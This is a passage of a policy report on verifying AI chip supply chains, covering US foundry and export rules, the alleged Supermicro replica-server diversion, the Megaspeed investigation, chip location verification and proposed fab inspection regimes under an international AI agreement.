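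### Certifying designers and packagers

The foundry rules provide for certifying the companies that design and package chips, but they don't require anyone to inspect the fab that makes them. A Common Criteria laboratory would visit each plant, and the Defense Department would want security clearances for the plant's staff. The committee that maintains the approved lists looks mostly at a company's ownership, history and compliance. It may require an on-site review before approving an applicant, but it doesn't have to.

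This rule suits the Sophgo case, where the fab knew too little about its customer and more cameras on the production line would not have helped. It gives the fab a simple reason to stop an order even when it can't prove that the customer is lying. Because the presumption applies automatically, a salesperson at the fab has less room to accept a doubtful explanation in order to keep a large account.

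Designer approval is probably the weaker part. An approved designer can clear its own chip with a datasheet, and a company with a clean record may change owners, run short of money or employ someone willing to place an order for a friend. The committee can remove a company from the list, but only after someone notices the problem. A small designer with one product has less to lose from a false attestation than a well-known company such as Apple or Nvidia, and more of the applicants are likely to be small designers as the list grows.

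Packagers are better placed to attest to the transistor count because they handle the finished chip and can count what goes into it. They also have an incentive to please their customers, but an approved packager that lied for one would risk losing its place on the list and much of its other advanced business. When TSMC or Samsung packages its own dies, the same company makes the chip and attests to the count. The rule is meant to stop customers from deceiving fabs. A fab that wanted to help a customer cheat could still give a false count, and the bureau would need an inspector or an informant to find out.

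The lists have little effect on production that doesn't need American approval. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes the Chinese packager Tongfu, which holds a permanent licence to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer at plants in Suzhou and Penang. As a Chinese company, Tongfu can't become an approved OSAT, so a fab can't rely on its transistor counts. But this doesn't stop Tongfu from packaging dies made in Chinese fabs or smuggled to it.

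An international agreement on AI could adopt the US presumption that advanced chips are AI chips until someone shows otherwise, since any inspector can ask which process a fab used. The US lists of trusted designers and packagers would be harder to adopt. The United States can choose whom to trust because it sees China as the adversary and can exclude Chinese companies. Under an agreement between the two countries, each would want to vouch for its own companies, and neither would have much reason to accept the other's list without visiting the plants.

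## Export checks on Nvidia chips and servers after they leave the factory

Approving designers and packagers makes it harder for a false customer to get dies made, but does little to stop a buyer from ordering genuine accelerators and sending them elsewhere. To catch such buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies on end-use checks, which are visits to buyers before or after a shipment. After a shipment, an official goes to the address in the paperwork, compares the goods there with the sales records and asks how the buyer is using them.

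American officials have no legal power to search a building in another country, so they need both the buyer and the host government to agree to a visit. When the bureau's agents checked the cloud company Megaspeed in Singapore in 2025, they went with Singaporean law enforcement officials. The bureau's leverage is that it can stop future American exports to a company that refuses.

The bureau also has few resources for the job. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) blames a small budget and outdated technology for the bureau's trouble carrying out its existing checks. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar doesn't expect that to close the gap. A spending bill that Congress passed in January 2026 set aside at least $10 million (Mondaq,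 2026), about the price of 18 of the Nvidia servers that thieves and smugglers were after, to enforce the controls on who uses advanced chips and for what.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. But $95 million of the 2025 total came from Cadence, for exporting chip-design software and hardware to companies on the Entity List, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone finds smuggled servers.

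### The dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Press reports identify the servers' maker as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers with Nvidia accelerators. The prosecutors' press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

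Prosecutors allege that the three directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in the company's name. The manufacturer shipped the servers through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. False documents allegedly convinced the manufacturer's compliance staff that the buyer would use the servers itself.

According to the release, the buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, though some press reports give this figure as the value of the diverted goods. Prosecutors say goods worth at least $510 million reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The full amount is presumably larger.

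The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after the real servers had gone to China. The manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, moved labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and packed everything into the manufacturer's own boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The release doesn't state whether the replicas fooled the auditors or the Commerce official.

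Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, under an agreement with prosecutors. His plea supports their account, but he is awaiting sentencing and so has a reason to please them, and his plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang. Supermicro is not a defendant. It says it is cooperating and that an independent review found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme (UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

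### What a better inspection would have found

By comparing the serial numbers on the boxes with the sales list, an inspector can find missing or duplicate numbers but can't distinguish a server from a replica with the right sticker. According to the prosecutors, the deception relied entirely on this weakness.

Switching on some of the machines would have exposed the replicas at once. The inspector would pick boxes at random, plug in the servers and have each one list its parts. Testing one server would be enough if they were all dummies, and testing five would give a 97% chance of finding a dummy if half were genuine (1 − 0.5⁵). A warehouse might not have enough power to run an AI server at full load, but the server would only need to start and list its parts. The smugglers would probably respond by building cheap working machines that report false part numbers.

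A cryptographic challenge, like the one Seagate's drives have to answer, would expose impostors. The inspector sends a fresh random number for the accelerator to sign with its factory-installed key, which an impostor doesn't have. The main remaining trick is to pass the number over the internet to the real chip in China and return its signature. An inspector in the room can prevent this by disconnecting the network or timing the answer.

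| Check | What it would have added | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers on labels | A count, and any missing or duplicate numbers | Stickers from the real servers, or copies |
| Switching on a random sample | Proof that the machines work | Cheap machines programmed to report the wrong parts |
| Cryptographic challenge | Proof that the genuine chip answered | Relaying the challenge to a chip elsewhere, or stealing its key |

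None of these checks shows where the chip will go afterwards. It would also help to inspect at short notice, as nuclear inspectors do at enrichment halls, because the brokers could stage the warehouse only by knowing an inspection was coming. The warehouse was itself a warning sign, since accelerators lose value quickly and an honest buyer has little reason to leave them in boxes for months.

### Megaspeed

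Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off in 2023 from a Chinese gaming business, quickly became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. It and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the case in a joint statement in November 2026, summarised by MeriTalk. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents carried out their on-site check with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed the company's chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the lead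 in what became a criminal investigation.

American officials had visited at least once before, in September 2024, when they found some of the chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre belonging to a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to a New York Times report relayed by 聯合新聞網. They suspected that the chips might be on their way to China but had no conclusive evidence. Chips may be in boxes because they are about to be shipped elsewhere, or because the data centre is not ready to install them. Officials could have settled the question by recording the identity of each boxed chip and returning a few months later to check for the same ones.

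On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the Singapore check, Commerce announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Officials will normally refuse licences to supply them. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, that isn't a finding that diversion took place.

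Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argued that the US blacklisting of Megaspeed would have little effect because it lacked a designation extending it to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made. If so, the blacklisting should stop Megaspeed from getting the best chips, and any loophole would apply only to weaker ones.

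Nobody has publicly proved that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The joint statement announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Singapore's police investigated her over suspected false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence of an offence, but they warned her for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people (HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of smuggling.

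The visits still had some effect. By the time the New York Times reported on the investigation in 2025, Megaspeed had stopped placing new orders. An end-use check can give a seller a reason to stop supplying a customer long before anyone could prove a crime, but the seller may already have delivered billions of dollars' worth of chips by then.

### Testing H200s before export

The United States also requires some chips to be tested before export. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed case by case any application to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X or weaker accelerators to China. It previously reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. The exporter must certify that an outside laboratory in the United States will test the product before it is exported.

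The laboratory confirms the chip's technical capabilities. Mondaq lists the figures that an applicant has to supply:

- total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on
- memory bandwidth
- the speed of its connections to other chips
- the amount of memory in the package
- peak power at full performance

The applicant must also explain any changes to the specifications. The rule calls for "a qualified third-party testing lab", but Mondaq's summary gives no criteria for what counts as qualified. A Common Criteria laboratory, by contrast, needs a licence from a certification body.

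This performance test checks whether the chip is more powerful than the policy allows. It can't rule out tampering, because a dormant Trojan would leave the speed and memory figures unchanged. A dishonest manufacturer could also pass the test by switching off part of a stronger chip beforehand and giving the customer a way to switch it on later. Nor would the test reassure a Chinese buyer worried about an American backdoor, who might reasonably dislike the extra stop in the United States.

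The US testing requirement also raises money. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on imports of these accelerators unless they are for the US technology supply chain. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer has to enter the United States for testing, so it incurs the tariff.

Most of what the exporter has to certify or document concerns the sale rather than the chips. The total processing performance (TPP) of its exports to China and Macau must be less than half that of its shipments to US customers for domestic use. If those customers had received 200,000 H200s, for example, fewer than 100,000 could go to China. The exporter must also certify that US customers won't face delays and that the order won't take fab capacity away from them.

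The exporter submits the customer's procedures for screening its users, describes the physical security at the destination, and confirms that no prohibited party will get remote access. If the customer has users in China, Russia or any of six other listed places, the exporter must name those users and their owners. An honest exporter can check some of this information against company registers, but much of it comes from the customer. The front company in the Supermicro case allegedly supplied false records about these matters.

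Washington has approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily, but approval doesn't mean the chips were shipped. By late 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

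### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification could cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. Most proposals reuse the cryptographic challenge, but send it over the internet from a trusted computer, called a landmark, and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid signature back within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in China.

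The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Passing the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. To cheat, the owner would need to extract the chip's key and use it on a computer near the landmark.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to confirm that it is at the address on its licence.

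Avellar compares this method with visits and with video inspections, in which an auditor directs someone on site who has a camera. Another IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimates the cost of the software.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High, mostly staff time | A few high-risk buyers | Shows only what is there on the day |
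| Video inspection | Lower | More buyers for the same staff | Easier to stage, or to fake with AI-generated video |
| Timed challenge | Probably under $1 million to set up and run for several years | Any suitable chip that is switched on and connected | Sees little during shipping and storage |

A cost of $1 million would come to about $1.14 for each of the 879,000 chips approved for China. That excludes the cost of investigating alarms, which could easily be larger.

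The blind spot in storage matters because prosecutors allege that the Supermicro replicas stood in for servers in storage. A regulator could address it by requiring every new server to answer a challenge by a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery. Under that rule, the servers allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, before the manufacturer's audit in August. The buyer could have claimed that its data centre wasn't ready, but an inspector would then have known which serial numbers to ask for and could have switched those servers on. Avellar suggests a similar combination, in which the cheap timed check runs continuously and an anomaly leads to a video call or a visit.

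Avellar would also let the exporter or an accredited outside auditor do the checks. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. Creating one would save the bureau some travel, but an auditor paid by the exporter would have the same reason to be lenient as a laboratory that certifies fabs.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual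 defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

The law's effect depends largely on which mechanism the department accepts. The draft would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If a signed statement from the buyer were enough, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already know how to fake. CSET concluded in September that location signals were the cheapest of the three options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

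The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The company told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was a "drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, but that comparison leaves out any diversion that nobody has found.

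Nvidia has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software lets a customer prove the identity and location of its chips when the bureau inspects them. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery. It has announced no start date for the software requirement and no penalties for ignoring it.

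A program on the customer's server collects data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program's code is public. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports three generations of accelerator but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The bureau would have to rely on weaker evidence for H100s and H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation and were among the chips that the Supermicro indictment described as restricted.

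Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but DIGITIMES expects the industry to make 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 alone. The first customers to install such software are likely to be those with nothing to hide. Since Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service, a government that did not trust Nvidia would want to send the challenges from its own landmark servers.

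Locating a diverted chip does not recover it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The law would give the government power over smuggled chips, but any foreign buyer would have to accept that Washington could refuse to renew the licence of a chip it had paid for.

### Renting chips abroad

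A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in Malaysia. Location checks would not detect this, because every accelerator would be in its declared place and pass a cryptographic challenge. The bureau's November 2026 rule is meant to prevent such rentals by controlling data centres as well as destinations.

An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-accelerator servers, reach the limit. Data centres that operate as a single pool count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting an order. A customer could still rent 700 H200s from each of several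 unconnected providers, but would find it awkward to train one large model across them. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the data centre's use is reported to the bureau.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Similar controls apply to the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers only preapproved organisations.

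Chip inspections do little to help enforce the data-centre limit, because the evidence is in contracts, payments and records of who used the machines, all held by the data centre. According to Holland & Knight, exporters have to find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell them enough, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. This gives exporters a strong reason not to sell to a secretive data centre. A data centre that gives convincing false answers is harder to stop, since exporters have no right to search its records and US officials have no right to search its warehouse.

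## Proposals to inspect AI chip fabs under an international agreement

American export rules depend on the US government's power over companies that need American technology. Under an agreement between rival states, each side would want to check for itself what the other's fabs produce. Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for inspecting fabs under such an agreement, usually as part of a proposal to limit the computing power anyone can use to train an AI model. The plans differ mainly in whether inspectors only count the chips or also examine their circuits.

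### What the proposals ask of a fab

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that accelerators should record their own activity. A chip's firmware would occasionally save part of the AI model in its memory, and inspectors could later use these records to look for a prohibited training run. The fab would have to let monitors count the chips leaving its production lines, to start a directory of who owns each one. It would also have to build into each chip the circuits that the record-keeping relies on, including a permanent identity number and a mechanism that allows only approved firmware to run.

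Shavit expected the count to be fairly easy, because fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023. Checking the circuits is harder. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the security circuitry, which would let a distrustful government search it for backdoors but wouldn't show that the fab had printed that design. Shavit treats full protection against supply-chain sabotage as beyond the paper's scope.

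Baker gives a more detailed plan for the count in an appendix to his study of nuclear treaties. Instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, would measure how much the fab produces. Inspectors would compare the result with the fab's purchases of materials and with what leaves the site. They would also check the building against its plans to look for secret rooms. (Nuclear inspectors call this "design information verification", where "design" refers to the building rather than the chips.) Baker offers the system as evidence that familiar methods could work, not as a policy recommendation. Chipmakers would probably object most to the instruments, which could stop production if they malfunctioned and, depending on their placement, could reveal manufacturing recipes.

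Scher and Thiergart would rely more on people. Inspectors would audit the fab's inventory and interview its employees, and cameras would monitor the site continuously. The inspectors would check that the fab had the capacity it declared, built the agreed security features into its chips and made no unauthorised chips. International inspectors might also evaluate the chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips matched them.

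*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar inspections to enforce a maximum output or restrict production to authorised designs. It also lists shutting fabs down, which governments could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. A closed fab is much easier to verify than a working one because inspectors don't need to see process recipes or count dies.

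The broadest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would require monitoring of processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant without acceptable tracking would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body was satisfied. Member governments could also cap the world's annual output.

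The halt is a clever provision because a fab that argued with its inspectors would lose revenue every day, whereas at Votkinsk the Soviet side could argue about the X-ray machine while missiles continued to leave the plant. The inspectors' governments could abuse the same rule by finding fault with a rival's fab. The monitoring methods might have limited such abuse, but the draft leaves them to an unwritten annex.

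*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also proposes monitoring chip designers' software. A designer needs a process design kit, a package of data and rules specific to one fab, before that fab can make its chip. Fabs and design-software companies could withhold their tools from anyone working on a prohibited chip. Scher also says leading fabs know a lot about their customers' designs, though the US Bureau of Industry and Security was less confident of that when it wrote its foundry rules. Scher also suggests taking apart finished chips, which would be more reliable.

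Baker and colleagues assume that the verifier may not trust the designer or the fab. They suggest extensive disclosure of designs and physical examination of chips. For the separate monitoring devices they also propose, they would take apart a random sample and oversee manufacturing. These two checks can only partly replace each other, because taking chips apart can't reveal any that the fab left out of the batch.

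### A fab regime step by step

None of these plans includes a full procedure for inspecting a fab. One possible regime combines them with controls that smart-card plants and nuclear inspectors already use.

First, each state registers its advanced fabs, mask shops, HBM plants and packagers, along with the serial number of every lithography machine (which projects a mask's pattern onto a wafer). Inspectors compare each building with its plans. Lithography machine makers hand over their sales records so that inspectors can look for machines that were sold but not registered. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. New fabs built to similar guidelines could bring in all blank wafers through one entrance, where a single instrument could count them.

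The designer then freezes the design by depositing the layout file in a store that opens only with both sides present. Inspectors record a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. They can do this without reading the file, but a team that both sides accept must search the design for backdoors before it is frozen, because any that remain would be frozen with it. Designers often revise a chip to fix faults, so the regime needs a quick way to approve a new version and start a new round of samples.

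The mask shop then compares each finished mask with the frozen file while an inspector watches, and assigns the mask a number. The fab keeps the masks in a monitored store and logs which masks it uses on each wafer. Inspectors choose a few lots and compare this log with the lithography machines' records. Machine hours that no declared lot explains would suggest that someone had used an extra mask or run extra wafers.

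Inspectors begin counting wafers as they enter the fab. If a fab starts 10,000 accelerator wafers a month and each takes ten weeks to process, about 23,000 unfinished wafers are inside at any time, so comparing one month's input with the same month's output would reveal little. Inspectors have to track numbered wafers from start to finish, including any that the fab breaks.

The fab should also give each die an identity while it is still on the wafer. The wafer's number and the die's position on it are enough, and the fab could write them into the die during the electrical test. The packager could then tell loose dies apart.

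Inspectors take samples of both failed and working dies before the wafers leave the fab, and a jointly supervised laboratory compares the samples with the frozen design. The fab seals the remaining wafers in boxes, and an inspector opens them at the packager. Inspectors later take a few packaged accelerators in case someone has swapped dies.

The last step is to check the chips against the records when they arrive. MIRI's draft would require 14 days' notice of every transfer of AI chips and let inspectors watch. Each government would also keep a register of the location and chips of each large cluster on its territory, and update it at least every 90 days. Avellar points out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. The fab's list would supply that record. Avellar also recommends checking the credentials of the people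 who receive the inspectors, because a defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Suppose wafer 4,471 has 60 dies, of which 42 pass the test. The laboratory takes one of the 18 failures, and the inspectors watch the plant shred the other 17. The packager breaks one good die and turns the other 41 into accelerators. Forty go into five servers, and one stays in stock as a spare. All 60 dies have an entry, so any accelerator that turns up with a 61st identity from that wafer has a forged identity.

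### The chip balance and the yield problem

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each makes 600,000 dies. Suppose it declares a yield of 60% but achieves 70%.

| Dies per month | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 360,000 | 420,000 |
| Rejected | 240,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Each month, the fab records 60,000 good dies as scrap, enough for 7,500 eight-accelerator servers a month, or 90,000 a year. The wafer count is correct, every mask is genuine, and a laboratory would find nothing wrong with any chip.

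Inspectors could catch a fab lying about its yield by reading the electrical test results for every wafer. But these results also show how often the process fails and where on the wafer, which would help a competitor judge how mature the process is. Customers could use the yield to estimate the fab's costs. If a wafer costs $16,000 to make (an illustrative figure), a good die costs about $444 at a 60% yield and $381 at 70%. A customer who knew the true yield would ask for a lower price.

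A better method is to count the rejects and require the plant to shred every die it doesn't declare good, with inspectors present. A fab that declares 240,000 rejects but has only 180,000 must still bring 240,000 dies to the shredder. If it makes up the difference with good dies, it gains nothing from the lie. Inspectors therefore don't need to know whether a particular die works. Under MIRI's draft, broken and surplus finished AI chips similarly count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule would need to cover bare dies too, especially since some rejected dies work once the test house disables their faulty sections.

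The fab could keep the 60,000 good dies and shred dummies in their place. A quarter of the rejects would then be dummies, so examining ten at random would give a 94% chance of finding at least one. Leaving the rejects in position on their numbered wafer until a camera has counted them would also help.

This method lets the fab keep its test results private, but it doesn't fully hide the yield. Anyone who knows that an honest fab made 600,000 dies in a month and shredded 180,000 can work out that 70% were good. To hide the yield, the two sides could enter the totals into a jointly built calculator that displays only whether they balance. They would have to trust the calculator and agree on how large a discrepancy to ignore. If they ignored 0.1%, a careful cheat could remove 600 dies a month, or 7,200 a year. The fab could instead report combined totals for several products, which would show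 inspectors only an average yield. But the same percentage tolerance on a larger total would let the fab hide more dies.

The memory makers' records provide another check, because the hidden dies would need 480,000 HBM stacks, at eight per accelerator. This check works best when the memory comes from another country.

### Ways to cheat and the checks against them

Baker lists many of the ways a state could get undeclared chips, with at least two checks for each. The table adds ways to alter the chips and some weaknesses of the checks.

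| How to cheat | What should expose it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run extra wafers on a declared line | Instruments on the machines, and records of blank wafer purchases | The fab bypasses an instrument and buys wafers from a secret supplier |
| Record good dies as rejects | Supervised destruction of all rejects, with samples | The theft is smaller than the permitted discrepancy |
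| Record accelerator wafers as another product | Mask logs, and images that show the size of the dies | The accelerator consists of several small dies |
| Hide machines in a declared fab | Checks of the building against its plans, and machine makers' sales records | The machine maker helps to hide the sale |
| Build a secret fab | Satellites, suppliers' records and challenge inspections | Nobody knows where to look |
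| Alter the design or a mask | Design review, mask logs and delayering | The backdoor is too subtle, or the altered cells look like the originals |
| Steal or swap dies in transit | Seals, video and a check of identities on arrival | Someone opens a seal without detection and forges the identities |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site | The chips are dummies |
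| Copy a registered chip's identity | A cryptographic challenge, and a search for duplicates | Someone has stolen the original chip's key |
| Tamper with chips after delivery | Inspections of random samples, and video | The alteration leaves no visible trace |

Because owners could fake the destruction of old chips, Baker suggests that they could instead be required to store the chips until they are obsolete. He counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable.

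Inspectors may place too much confidence in having many layers of checks when one government controls the fab and its suppliers. If five independent checks each have a 50% chance of missing a violation, all five will miss only about 3% of violations. But if the same ministry can falsify the records that three of the checks depend on, the other two will both miss 25%. Some checks should therefore rely on the inspectors' own instruments or on evidence from abroad.

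### Could inspections start within a year?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of fab inspections as "high" and estimate that they would take less than a year to set up. This is believable for cameras and inventory audits at a cooperative fab. Smart-card auditors have already visited the TSMC plant that runs its 5- and 3-nanometre processes. A count that would convince a rival state would probably take longer, even after the governments had agreed to it.

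The parties are far from agreeing. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist. Most leading fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so the parties would also have to settle who could consent to inspections there. Even after the Soviet Union had accepted X-rays of its missile canisters in principle, it took almost 21 months from the inspectors' arrival to get the X-ray machine working.

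Finding qualified inspectors would also take time. If each of two dozen fabs needed 30 resident inspectors, the maximum allowed at Votkinsk, the inspectorate would have to hire 720 people, not counting those for memory plants and packagers. The inspectors would need to understand lithography records well enough to notice a false one. Most people with that knowledge probably work for chipmakers, and a fab may not want a competitor's former engineer on its production floor.

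The cost of inspections may be manageable. Baker estimates that interruptions from chip inspections would cost about 0.006% of the world's economic output under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, compared with about 0.002% for nuclear inspections. But he assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without stopping production, and he warns that the cost could otherwise be much higher. The estimate won't be reliable until engineers have tested the inspection instruments in a working fab.

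Fab inspections also can't account for accelerators that companies already own. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Anyone caught with an unregistered accelerator could claim it was made before the agreement. Writing the date of manufacture into each new chip would weaken that claim, but only if no one could change the date.

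MIRI's draft would give governments 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. MIRI expects data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A state that hid a month's 60,000 good dies in one place would therefore run a serious risk of discovery. Spreading them across hundreds of small sites would lower that risk but make the chips hard to use together.

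Shavit expected unmonitored older chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. MIRI's draft would slow this because it also restricts research into better AI chips. The older chips would remain competitive until they wore out, which would take a few years, judging by the drafters' figure for a chip's working life.

Scher and Thiergart think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that whistleblowers might be enough to expose one. Their case is good for the newest processes, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines these processes use. Inspectors could learn much of what they need from a list of ASML's customers. But chipmakers reached 14 nanometres without EUV machines, and a state willing to use more electricity could make less efficient accelerators in a fab that is not on that list.

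A chip inspectorate would probably need help from intelligence agencies to find secret fabs, as nuclear inspectors have. By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In three, it did so mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Governments may hesitate to share information about chip fabs if doing so would expose their spies.

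China is the hardest case for the one-year estimate. MIRI's drafters base their optimism largely on the dominance of TSMC, ASML and a few memory makers, though they acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. Inspectors would learn less from foreign sales records about a fab that buys Chinese machines and pairs its dies with Chinese memory, so they would need access to those suppliers as well as to the fab. China could also object to the draft's rule that transfers of chipmaking equipment require consensus among the treaty's leading members, because the rule would let its rivals block its purchases.

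### Mask changes and witnesses

Baker and colleagues heard that many of a fab's staff would normally know about an altered mask. Approvals for the change should also leave records. Inspectors could ask staff who requested, approved and loaded a mask, then compare their answers with the log.

Employees could also report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. A mask engineer might then notice that a mask in daily use was missing from the declared list. Scher recommends financial rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

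If, for illustration, 50 people know about an altered mask and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A state that ordered the alteration could lower both the number of people and their chance of reporting it by restricting the work to ten trusted people and threatening them with prison for treason. If each then had a 0.2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would fall to 2%.

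Interviews have the same weakness. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. But a mask engineer who was following that government's orders would then have to answer questions in front of its representatives. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

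### Monitoring devices outside the chip

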